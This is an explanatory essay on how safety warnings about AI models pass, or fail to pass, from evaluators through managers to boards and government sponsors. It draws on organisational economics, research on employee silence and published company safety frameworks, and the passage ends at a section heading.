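# How safety information reaches, or fails to reach, the boards and government sponsors of AI developers

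## Who needs to know what in an organisation that builds AI?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models and sell access to them. Before a release, evaluators test what a new model can do, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Other specialists build safeguards, protect the model from theft and monitor how people use it. These technical staff are usually the first to learn of a danger, but few can stop a release. That power belongs to executives and the board, the directors legally responsible for overseeing the company and its chief executive. Some projects also have a sponsor, often a government department, which authorises and funds the work and answers for it to the public.

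Safety information means anything that bears on whether a system or project could cause serious harm. It reaches the people in charge through escalation, in which someone passes a concern to a person with more authority to act on it. Information is filtered when it arrives late, in a milder form, or not at all, whether or not anyone intends this. Filtering happens in every large organisation, but the people in charge of an AI company may be deciding on a release that could do harm far outside the company, and they may have only the filtered information.

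### The reporting chain

An evaluator decides how to run a test and what to write about it, and can rerun a test that looks wrong if there is time. The team lead assigns staff and time, and decides which findings go into the team's report and how prominently they appear. A research executive can typically stop a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or press for a delay. The chief executive can delay or cancel the model's release. A board committee, made up of a few directors who follow safety more closely than their colleagues, can demand reports. The full board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. A government sponsor can withdraw funding, and a regulator can enforce whatever law applies.

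Two companies have published their own versions of this chain in some detail. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 rulebook for severe risks, staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report, together with any "noteworthy observations" that affect how to read them. The report goes to a Safety Advisory Group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for deeper study. It only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, with or without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board may reverse them.

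Anthropic has a similar rulebook, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the July 2026 version, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board receives the report and the internal criticism after that approval. The board itself must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026).

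At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the ordinary decisions, and directors have the power to step in. Governments are further removed from these decisions. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, requires companies that sign it to give the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time a model goes on the market. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

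### A doubt, one week before release

Imagine a company seven days from releasing a model. The model has scored well below the company's threshold for helping a novice make a biological weapon. An evaluator notices that the test allowed the model only one attempt at each question, whereas a determined attacker would try many times. The score rises in a few quick runs that allow ten attempts. The evaluator now thinks the test probably understates the model's capability, but has too few runs to tell whether the true score is above the threshold, and a proper rerun would take two weeks.

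For a director to hear of this, each of the following people has to pass it on:

1. The evaluator, who must decide that a handful of trial runs is worth reporting.
2. The team lead, who must put it in the report as a reason to distrust the score.
3. The research executive, who must take it to the company's internal safety review group.
4. The chair of that group, who must carry it into the recommendation to the chief executive.
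5. The chief executive, who must include it in what the board committee receives.

Once safety information reaches a board committee, its chair must raise it with the other directors. Companies can reduce the number of people who must pass the information on. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, for instance, OpenAI promised its board committee regular contact with safety and security staff, though these meetings may not take place in the week when the committee needs the information.

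### Kinds of safety information

If the model had simply scored above the threshold, the evaluator's finding would have been much harder to leave out of the report. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, so readers expect to see the score and know what a high one means.

A doubt about a test has no such reserved place. Such doubts, especially the most important ones, also tend to concern reassuring scores, which few people have a reason to re-examine. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but one that fails may only have been prompted badly. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do, a rule it repeats in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026.

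The evaluator's discovery has a close real parallel. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2023) that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low, and its staff had recorded the gaps in an internal report, so the doubt was at least written down. By February 2026, the company was describing a broader difficulty: it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds, for AI that can do AI research, and doing so required more subjective assessments than the company liked. If that continues, a growing share of what a board needs to know will be doubts rather than test scores.

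Incidents, by contrast, get lost because the evidence is scattered across teams. One team may have a log and another a customer complaint. The European Commission's chapter acknowledges that the relevant information may be fragmented or overwritten by the time a company realises that a serious incident has occurred. At OpenAI, a possible incident can come to light through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then assess whether it qualifies as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. A mistake at this stage can prevent everyone above them from learning of the incident.

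A missed safeguard leaves no record, so somebody has to compare what happened with what the plan required. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The company argued that the delay had improved the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months. Although the lapse seems minor, one lesson Anthropic drew was that it needed a better process for tracking its own compliance. Without such a process, an organisation would not know whether its lapses were minor.

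An engineer may think the company is releasing models faster than anyone can understand them. This kind of safety information is probably the easiest to lose, because it isn't tied to a particular test, model or report and nobody has the job of receiving it. Regulators have the same gap. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter complained that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the Office's work.

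### Formal and real authority

Directors who can overrule a chief executive may still have little control over what the company does. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain this by distinguishing formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). They observe that shareholders have limited control over the board, and that top executives may dominate the board but often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions.

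"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior, who has the right to decide, and a subordinate, who looks into the options and proposes one. The superior learns what each option is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by putting in more effort. A superior who knows what the options are worth picks the best one for herself. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The subordinate's preference therefore wins with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose, for illustration, that directors have a 10% chance of understanding a release for themselves and staff have a 90% chance. The staff proposal then prevails 81% of the time, even though the directors keep the right to reject it.

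Trust makes this stronger. In the model, the superior's benefit from a little more study is (1 − α*e*)*B*, where *B* is the value to her of her own best option and α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. This benefit falls as α or *e* rises, so a board with able and well-meaning researchers has good reason to study less, and it then depends more on what they choose to tell it.

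Aghion and Tirole also ask when a subordinate gains by making the superior's investigation easier. Let β be the average fraction of his own benefit that the subordinate keeps when the superior chooses. The subordinate gains by helping only if β is greater than *e*. With *e* at nine tenths, a purely self-interested subordinate would brief the superior only if he expected to keep more than nine tenths of what he wanted. The assumption of pure self-interest fits many evaluators badly, because they want the board to know, but it may better fit an executive who has promised customers a launch date.

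The model also helps explain why doubts are easily lost. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the recipient can verify it without effort or expense, and soft if the recipient cannot verify it and must treat it as only a suggestion. The low score in the example looks hard, since anyone can check it against the threshold, but the evaluator's unease is soft. Rerunning the test would turn that unease into hard information, but it takes two weeks and the release is one week away.

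Aghion and Tirole's basic model assumes that the subordinate's favourite option always does the superior at least some good, which is in doubt when that option is a release that may be dangerous. They also consider a variant in which one option causes a loss. An uninformed superior can then protect herself by refusing to sign until she has seen hard information that rules the bad option out. A board with no biologists could likewise demand evidence that the AI model falls below the threshold. In the example, it would receive the original score, which seems to provide that evidence. The board would have to hear the evaluator's doubt to learn that the score does not.

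Timing also gives subordinates more control. Urgent decisions leave a superior little time to investigate, and Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. They also analyse an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without permission and the superior can reverse the decision later, at some loss. The superior then intervenes only after learning that letting the decision stand would cause a large loss. A board that can reverse a release is in a similar position. To use that power, it needs to know that something is wrong and that the problem is serious enough to justify the disruption.

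### Filtering as necessary selection

Directors don't need to see everything. Many sit on several boards and work for each one part-time. Tests of a single model produce many results, and most tests have some flaw. Judging which flaws matter takes the expertise of the people who ran the tests, so a board that received every doubt would have to ask those same people which ones to read. Anthropic's disclosures of October 2024, for example, include the weak test techniques and the three-day delay, but also a question that a director could safely skip, about whether changing some placeholder tasks had also required a change to the policy.

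Aghion and Tirole give another reason to keep superiors partly uninformed. Close supervision discourages subordinates from investigating, because an informed superior may overrule whatever they propose. Some overload at the top therefore protects initiative below, and Aghion and Tirole conclude that optimal organisations are, in a sense, always overloaded. This reasoning applies better to product teams, who want their own projects chosen, than to evaluators, who may well investigate harder if they know that someone with power will read the result.

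Some companies have written rules for which safety concerns reach the board, and when. Anthropic gives its board quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches of its policy, and notifies the board promptly when an investigation both substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk. This is a sensible way to limit the demands on directors' attention, but a report made a week before a release could still be under investigation, and unknown to the board, on launch day. The EU chapter addresses who chooses what the board sees. In its recommended arrangement, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, since a person responsible for the launch has a stake in what the board reads about it.

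An omission is harmful when the missing fact would have changed what the recipient did and the recipient had no other way to learn it in time. By that standard, the team lead in the example can leave out the software version, the number of questions and a dozen small faults in the scoring, but omitting the single-attempt problem would be harmful. If the chief executive tells the committee only that the model scored below the threshold, that is true, but the directors will have no reason to ask for the extra two weeks.

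## Why do people who see a problem soften it or keep quiet?

In the example, a few quick runs suggest that the reassuring score is too low. The evaluator has told nobody yet, and no colleague will notice if the evaluator never mentions the runs. Even honest, careful evaluators may stay silent in this position because they dislike giving bad news, worry about their careers, expect nobody to act, want to protect colleagues, or aren't sure the problem is real.

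### The discomfort of giving bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described the MUM effect, short for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they tested whether bad content alone makes people hold a message back. Their experiment was designed to exclude other explanations, such as how the recipient had treated the messenger, the messenger's own connection with the message, and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering it. People were still more reluctant to pass on bad news. Some reluctance would therefore probably remain even if a company removed every career penalty for speaking up.

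The effect also appears outside the laboratory. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. In every city except Madrid, finders returned more of the cards that carried good news for the recipient than of those that carried bad news. The difference appeared only when the message was important, and important messages are the ones an organisation most needs.

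People may soften or withhold bad news because they privately fear distressing the recipient. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment with 309 people that varied whether news was good or bad and whether it was given in person, by text message or by email. Participants were most reluctant to give bad news, and the channel made no difference. This pattern fits a fear of causing distress better than a wish to look good. Moving a warning from a meeting to an email may therefore not make it much easier to give.

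These pressures are mild, and an evaluator has a professional duty that someone who finds a postcard does not. But an evaluator also has a boss, and research on organisations suggests that hierarchy makes the reluctance stronger.

### Careers and shares

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part time for a business degree. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to tell a superior about an issue they thought important. The most common fear, which 12 people mentioned, was being labelled something like "troublemaker" or "complainer". Eleven feared damaging a relationship, and nine feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion.

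Being labeled a "troublemaker" can harm an employee even if no manager decides to punish them. Milliken and colleagues use the interviews to build an account in which coworkers trust the person less and cooperate less, the person's work suffers, and promotion becomes less likely. Evaluators may be especially exposed to this because they often rely on product teams for early access to a model and on engineers for help running tests.

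Ambition seems to make employees filter more of what they tell their superiors. Milliken and colleagues cite Read's 1962 study of industrial hierarchies among the evidence that employees filter most when they want promotion and distrust their superior, although they call the evidence on this inconsistent. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a later survey of about 250 members of state government project teams, in which those with higher career aspirations were more likely to misreport.

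People who have to file regular reports can't easily keep quiet, but they tend to soften bad news. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) examined the records of 56 experienced software project managers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the managers biased their reports 60% of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so over 40% of reports made the project look better than it was and under 20% made it look worse.

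Some of the gap between a report and reality is honest error. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) uses a probabilistic model in which a manager can misjudge a project and then also slant the report. The slant heavily influenced the total distortion, so giving managers better measurements would leave much of the problem in place. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on systems for government agencies, found more bias on projects that were large, important and short of controls, and the first two traits also describe a flagship model release.

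Staff at AI companies may also have money at stake in company shares. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned, according to The Information. OpenAI has since dropped the policy, but an evaluator who delays a major release could still slightly reduce the value of their own savings and those of everyone on the team. This incentive to keep quiet may be growing, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year, according to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

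### Futility

Ten of the 40 people interviewed kept quiet because they thought speaking up would change nothing, and they may often have been right. MIT Sloan Management Review discusses three failed Canadian software projects in which staff reported the problems to people with the power to stop the work, but the work continued. Related research found that executives are more likely to ignore bad news from someone who has no official role in reporting it. This suggests they would be more likely to ignore an engineer who thinks the company is releasing models too fast than an evaluator whose job includes reporting test results.

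Morrison, See and Pan studied the sense of powerlessness in a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. They concluded that it is one of the root causes of silence, according to NYU Stern's summary, *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*.

Researchers use the term psychological safety for the belief that people in a group can speak up without punishment or humiliation. It helps with fear, but someone can feel safe and still see no point in speaking up. A manager who promises that nobody will suffer for raising a concern has therefore addressed only the fear. Staff also need to see that earlier warnings led to a rerun, a delay or at least a reasoned reply.

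### Loyalty and doubt

Eight interviewees stayed silent to protect somebody else. One did not want to make a retiring predecessor look bad. In the example, reporting the doubt would embarrass both the person who designed the single-attempt test, who may sit at the next desk, and the team lead, who has already told executives that the score is low.

People also bring rules about such situations with them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation and then surveys to study beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. Employees took these beliefs for granted, and held back even suggestions meant to help the company. *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a short summary of the research, lists five:

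- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take a suggestion as criticism.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You shouldn't go over the boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up has bad consequences for you.

The rule that people should have solid data before they speak up is probably the most damaging for safety information. It is good scientific practice for published results, but an evaluator who waits for the full rerun before raising a concern will raise it a week after the release.

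Employees were also less likely to report a potential problem if they felt responsible for it or if they thought there was still time to fix it, according to research in MIT Sloan Management Review. An evaluator who wrote a flawed test and found the flaw three months before the release would have both reasons to wait, although a warning would be easiest to act on then.

### The evaluator's choice in numbers

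Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to an expected-utility calculation, in which a person weighs each outcome by its likelihood. The calculation below applies this to the example, using invented numbers measured in months of the evaluator's pay.

- **Stating the doubt plainly** costs 0.5 in discomfort. It carries a 20% chance of a reputation for being difficult, which costs 10, and a 40% chance that the company reruns the test.
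- **Adding a vague caveat** to the report costs 0.1 in discomfort. It carries a 2% chance of the same reputation and a 5% chance of a rerun.
- **Saying nothing** has no immediate cost. If the problem is real, there is a 10% chance that someone later traces it to the evaluator, which costs 10. A caveat or a plain statement on file removes this risk.
- **A rerun that confirms the problem** is worth 15 to the evaluator, in credit and in relief at having prevented harm.

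Let *p* be the evaluator's estimate of the chance that the true score is above the threshold. Stating the doubt plainly is worth 6*p* − 2.5, the caveat is worth 0.75*p* − 0.3, and silence is worth −*p*.

| Chance that the problem is real | Say nothing | Add a vague caveat | State it plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.10 | −0.23 | −1.90 |
| 30% | −0.30 | −0.08 | −0.70 |
| 60% | −0.60 | +0.15 | +1.10 |

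With these numbers, the evaluator stays silent below about 17%, adds a caveat between 17% and 42%, and speaks plainly only above 42%. Softening happens in the middle range, where a caveat protects the evaluator from later blame but is very unlikely to lead to a rerun. Anyone who reads the file afterwards will find that the company had a warning.

At 30%, small changes in the workplace would make a plain warning worth more than the caveat. Doubling the chance that the warning leads to a rerun would make it worth +1.1, and halving the risk to the evaluator's reputation would make it worth +0.3. Real people may misjudge these risks, however. Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear, so they may overestimate the danger of speaking.

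An evaluator deciding whether to give a warning weighs the possible harm to the public only as much as they care about it. They might have similar reason to warn about a release that could injure thousands of people and one that could only embarrass the company, unless the company makes it worthwhile to speak up.

### Paying for early warnings

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, work out how an overseer could do that. In their model, an overseer hires someone to run a project. He chooses how hard to work, and she cannot see his choice. He then privately learns *x*, the probability that the project will succeed, and reports it, truthfully or not. She can cancel the project or let it run. If it runs, she gains *G* from success or loses *B* from failure. Ignoring his pay, she breaks even on average when *x* equals *B* / (*B* + *G*).

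A project manager who loses his reward if the project is cancelled will hide bad news that would lead the sponsor to cancel it. Even a 1% chance of success is worth more to him than a cancelled project. The best contract therefore pays him the most if the project succeeds, less if the sponsor cancels it after his warning, and the minimum if it fails without a warning.

Suppose success earns a bonus of $10,000 and the overseer cancels projects with less than a 40% chance of success. The payment for a warning should then be 40% of the bonus, or $4,000. Someone who sees a 25% chance of success expects only $2,500 from staying quiet, so he gives the warning. Someone who sees a 70% chance expects $7,000 from staying quiet, so he lets the project run.

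Warnings still have a drawback for the overseer. Once she cancels a project, nobody can find out how it would have ended, so she loses her best evidence of how hard the employee worked. A lazy employee is more likely to end up with a failing project, and he can now collect $4,000 for reporting it. To keep employees working hard, she has to raise the bonus for success.

Levitt and Snyder show that she does better by promising to cancel less often. If *G* and *B* are both $30 million, she breaks even at a 50% chance of success. With a cutoff of 40%, she lets a project with a 45% chance go ahead at an expected loss of $3 million. The loss is small on projects close to the break-even point, and she gains more from the stronger link between work and reward.

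Such a promise is hard to keep, because an overseer who hears "45%" will want to cancel. If she can't commit to it, she may do better not to ask for warnings. This is most likely when effort matters a lot and early news is of little use. Levitt and Snyder suggest that an overseer can keep herself from interfering by giving a team its own site and budget, or simply by being too busy, an idea they share with Aghion and Tirole.

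Another of their results applies to doubts like the evaluator's. Even if the employee's report is only a vague impression, on which nobody could base a contract, the overseer can get the same outcome by fixing the three levels of pay and letting the employee decide whether to cancel. An AI company could copy this by letting evaluators order a rerun without first convincing anyone that it is necessary.

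### When the bad news concerns safety

When a project's troubles are commercial, it may be reasonable for a board to let it continue so that people will report problems honestly, but the calculation changes when others bear the loss. Suppose a release would earn the company $30 million if it went well and cost it $30 million if it went badly. With a 95% chance of going well, the company expects to gain $27 million. If a bad outcome would cost $2.97 billion once harm to the public is included, the expected result is a loss of $120 million, and the break-even chance of success rises from 50% to 99%. A board that promised to let doubtful projects run, and set the cutoff using only the company's own losses, would be encouraging honesty by exposing the public to harm.

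The pay model also relies on failures becoming visible, since the lowest pay goes to people whose projects fail without a warning. An AI model that could help someone make a weapon might do no visible harm for years. Until then, the project looks successful, and people who kept quiet about the danger receive the bonus for success.

But a company can usually respond to a safety warning without cancelling the project. It can rerun tests, which adds information instead of destroying it as cancellation does. It can promise that a doubt will lead to more testing and that the release will go ahead if the tests turn out well, which protects the product team's reward without accepting the danger. Levitt and Snyder also find that honest warnings cost the overseer nothing extra when her response doesn't affect how the project turns out. One such response would be to keep the previous model ready for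 customers in case the new one is late.

Evaluators' pay also affects whether they report problems. Levitt and Snyder observe that independent auditors have no reason to hide bad news because they are not responsible for it. The exception is an auditor who later realises they missed something. The evaluator who wrote the single-attempt test is in that position, so keeping evaluators' bonuses separate from the launch date isn't enough. Evaluators also need to be able to report their own mistakes without losing much.

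A modest reward might be enough. In the worked example, offering the evaluator three weeks' pay for stating a doubt plainly would lower the threshold for doing so from 42% to about 29%. The evaluator would still leave weak doubts out of the report or put them in its caveats, so the company would not have to pay for every minor doubt.

Levitt and Snyder mention a cheaper solution for aircraft. Pilots have a strong reason to report faults because they fly with the passengers, and an airline that doubted its mechanics could make them fly too. AI staff are also exposed to the risks of the models they release, but an individual evaluator would bear only a small share of a widespread harm, and becoming known as difficult would hurt them more.

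### How well the evidence fits AI companies

Little of this research concerns people who test dangerous technology. The studies of the MUM effect mostly involve messengers with little at stake. The 40 interviewees were relatively young and inexperienced and were recalling past events, although Milliken and colleagues think interviewees who wanted to look good would have under-reported silence. The software managers were mainly hiding delays and faults. The 60% figure for biased reports is not an estimate for AI evaluations, partly because a test score is harder to slant than a general judgement of progress.

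We might expect more candour at AI companies. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that people with a stronger sense of personal morality were more willing to report bad news when a defective product could harm others, and many evaluators presumably chose the job because they worry about such harm. But their shares may be worth a great deal, and they work on large, important projects, where the survey of government systems found more bias.

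Laboratory experiments suggest that how much people disclose depends on their audience. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, people with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the receiver to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. If a board never asks about missing results, people are likely to withhold more of them.

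Recent journalism shows that some AI staff do speak up. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned in September 2026, a colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." By then, some employees at the leading companies were urging top executives to pause development, according to six people who spoke to The Irish Times. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. But reporters tend to hear from the people most willing to talk, and these accounts concern broad fears about the pace and control of AI, which are easier to share with colleagues than a doubt about a colleague's test.

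The group chat does match one finding from the interviews. Of the 34 people who had kept something from a superior, 26 believed that their colleagues knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it, which suggests that a worry can be widely known among staff and still not reach a manager.

*Call on AI Companies* is part of a campaign to make AI companies publish their whistleblowing policies, and it draws on interviews with current and former staff. Many interviewees did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One expected using it to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", a fear similar to that of being labelled in the older interviews. The campaigners were looking for gaps in protection, so their interviews are better evidence that this fear exists than of how common it is.

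*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), a trade-press article, reports a survey in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings for fear of damaging their reputation. "AI workers" is a broad term and may not refer to people who test the most capable models, and someone who says nothing in a meeting may still write to the team lead afterwards. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, with questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and has promised a report. As of December 2026, no published survey appears to measure how often technical staff at these companies withhold or soften safety information.

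## What happens to a warning as it passes through layers of management?

Suppose the evaluator does tell the team lead plainly that the single-attempt test probably understates what the model can do. The warning still has to get past four people, from the team lead up to the chief executive, before it reaches the board committee. If each of them passes on four warnings in five, which most managers would think a good record, the committee hears the warning 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of the time, or 41%.

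A warning can also weaken as managers pass it up. Suppose the evaluator estimates a 10% risk of serious harm from the release, and each manager lowers the figure they receive by 30% because they think evaluators tend to worry.

| After passing | Chance that the warning has survived | Risk estimate, if it has |
|---|---|---|
| The team lead | 80% | 7.0% |
| The research executive | 64% | 4.9% |
| The chair of the safety group | 51% | 3.4% |
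| The chief executive | 41% | 2.4% |

If the company delays any release with a risk above 5%, the second reduction in the risk estimate determines whether the launch is delayed, and that reduction is made two levels below anyone who could overrule the launch.

The economist Gordon Tullock described this kind of loss in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), calling it "whispering down the lane". Econlib's *Inside Leviathan* quotes his claim that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain, and also with the complexity of the message. "The model scored below the threshold" will survive four retellings better than "the model scored below the threshold when allowed one attempt, but scored higher in a few trial runs with ten attempts".

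*A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964), a short preview of the wider theory in *Inside Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1967), explains how officials' motives distort the information they pass on. Officials want promotion, security or success for their own programme, so their distortions often lean the same way and accumulate from level to level, whereas random mistakes would partly cancel out because some managers would make a risk sound worse. Leaders can end up with a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already thought. Downs also expected biased officials to favour policies that take too little account of uncertainty, especially under time pressure, which AI developers face in the last week before a release.

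### Is 0.8 realistic?

The figure of 0.8 is an assumption, but researchers have measured something close to it. *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* (Barndt, 1981) reviews role-playing experiments in which subordinates decided what to tell a supervisor. Independent judges had marked the important items beforehand. Subordinates passed on 63% and 77% of these items in two experiments set in research and development projects, and 72% in another set in a personnel department. If subordinates passed on 72% at each step, 27% of important items would get through four steps.

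In the personnel study, subordinates passed on 73% of all the information they had and almost the same share of the important items, so they did not favour what mattered. This weakens the argument that subordinates filter information sensibly, at least for people in a short role-play. Real evaluators know their subject better, which may help them choose what to pass on, but they may also withhold information to protect their careers.

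Multiplying the same probability four times also treats every warning as equally likely to pass each level. Suppose half of all warnings rest on strong evidence and pass each level 95% of the time, while the other half, like the evaluator's doubt, are tentative and pass 65% of the time. The average of the two rates is still 80%, but 81% of the strong warnings reach the top and only 18% of the tentative ones do. The board might think its reporting system worked well, because most of the warnings it heard would rest on strong evidence.

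Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, studied 9,765 employee suggestions at a consumer goods company. Middle managers in divisions with steeper hierarchies were less likely to send a suggestion to the global executives above them. Some economists have argued that extra layers should have the opposite effect, because a manager who knows that others will check an idea can risk sending up a doubtful one. Hierarchy made no visible difference when the same managers decided with local colleagues whether to pursue an idea. In follow-up laboratory experiments, people passed on far fewer ideas when they felt they had little control over the outcome, while fear of criticism mattered little. These suggestions were for better products, and a manager may feel more obliged to forward a warning of danger, but the result suggests that the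 sense of futility found among junior employees also affects the managers above them.

Layers don't always stop a warning, but one that reaches the top can still fail if everyone there thinks someone else should act on it. Brookings' *Big Bureaucracy* describes how the top of the US department responsible for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory grew from 10 layers in 1979 to 18 in 1998. If each layer passed on 80% of warnings, fewer than 2% would get through all 18. Yet when an espionage scandal broke, "half of Washington" turned out to have heard about the laboratory's weaknesses. The difficulty was finding anyone who could be held responsible for acting.

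### A second route to the top

An obvious remedy is to add a second reporting route. If two independent routes each deliver the warning 41% of the time, both fail about 35% of the time (0.59 × 0.59), so the warning arrives about 65% of the time.

Few real routes are independent. If the evaluator's warning also goes through the security team, but both routes end with the chief executive, the chance that it arrives is 61%, compared with 65% for two independent routes. If the routes share the research executive too, the chance is 56%. Shared beliefs reduce the chance more than shared managers do. When everybody has heard that the model passed its test, the head of security and the research executive may dismiss the doubt for the same reason, and in the extreme case the second route adds nothing. Both routes also depend on the evaluator raising the doubt.

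Downs thought overlapping channels and ways to bypass the middle levels were necessary, even though they look wasteful, because leaders need them to check how much the official channel distorts information. In the later book he added that leaders can also seek outside sources, reduce the number of levels, use messages that are hard to distort, such as a fixed figure that nobody may summarise, and correct for known biases. For example, a director who knew that four managers had each trimmed a figure by 30% could divide the reported 2.4% by 0.24 to recover the original 10%. But directors seldom know how much was trimmed, and they cannot correct a warning that never reached them.

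### What a manager who wants to launch can credibly report

The director's correction changes what managers have reason to report. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much an informed sender can credibly tell a receiver when their interests differ slightly and the receiver cannot check what the sender says.

Suppose a model's readiness for release is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The research executive knows the number. The board chooses how widely to release the model, from 0 (keep it in the laboratory) to 1 (offer it to everyone), and wants its choice to equal the readiness. The executive wants the board to choose a number 0.1 higher than the readiness. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the board's choice and the choice that side wants, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1.

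If the board believed exact reports, an executive with a model at 0.5 would report 0.6. The board would learn to subtract 0.1, the executive would add another 0.1, and the figures would soon be meaningless.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the executive can report only "not ready", which the board takes to mean anything below some boundary *a*, or "ready", which it takes to mean anything above. The board responds to each message by choosing the middle of the range, so it picks *a*/2 after "not ready" and (1 + *a*)/2 after "ready". At the boundary, the executive must have no preference between the two messages. That happens when the release the executive wants, *a* + 0.1, lies halfway between the board's two responses:

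*a* + 0.1 = ½ × [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2] = *a*/2 + 0.25

The solution is *a* = 0.3. The board chooses 0.15 after "not ready" and 0.65 after "ready", and the executive has no reason to lie about which side of 0.3 the model is on. The executive could credibly send a third message only if their bias were below one twelfth, or about 0.083.

For a bias of *b*, the boundary is 0.5 − 2*b*. As the bias grows, "not ready" covers a smaller range, which disappears at 0.25. At that bias or higher, the executive would always report "ready", so the board learns nothing from the report. In their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that credible reports divide into ranges like these, but the theorem is correct.

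With a bias of only 0.1, the word "ready" covers every estimate of readiness from 0.3 to 1. If the evaluator's doubt lowers the executive's estimate from 0.8 to 0.4, the executive can still say "ready" without lying, and the board approves the same release.

The board might even prefer to let the executive decide. Its average squared error is 0.083 if it hears nothing, 0.031 if it hears the two-way report, and only 0.01 if it delegates, since the executive's choice is always exactly 0.1 too high. Wouter Dessein made this argument for delegation in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), and it may help explain why directors so often defer to executives. But it is a poor guide to dangerous releases, because it rests on the assumption that a release that is slightly too wide is no worse than one that is slightly too narrow.

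The result also depends on the board being unable to check what it is told. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that hard information, which a sender can withhold but not falsify, is a separate case. A sceptical receiver can often get this kind of evidence by assuming the worst about anyone who doesn't produce it. A board can do this with a test score it knows exists, but not with a handful of trial runs it has never heard of.

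Middle managers can sometimes improve the information that reaches a leader. In a model by Hori (2008), a leader learns more by talking to one agent, who talks to a second, than by talking to both. An agent who expects to like the leader's reaction has less reason to slant the report, and this benefit outweighs the detail lost between the two agents. In *Designing Communication Hierarchies*, Migrow (2018) finds that a manager who can choose who talks to whom should group employees with similar biases. At an AI company, that would mean having evaluators pool their doubts among themselves before anyone with a launch date to meet sees them.

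Even an adviser who wants almost the same things as the board may recommend the wrong plan. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) describes an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about the merits of each project but places no value on doing none of them. The adviser then leans towards the project that looks better and is more likely to be approved, even when another would be better for both adviser and decision-maker. A research executive choosing between two launch plans might likewise recommend the one with cleaner test results when the other was safer.

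### Reporting what the boss already believes

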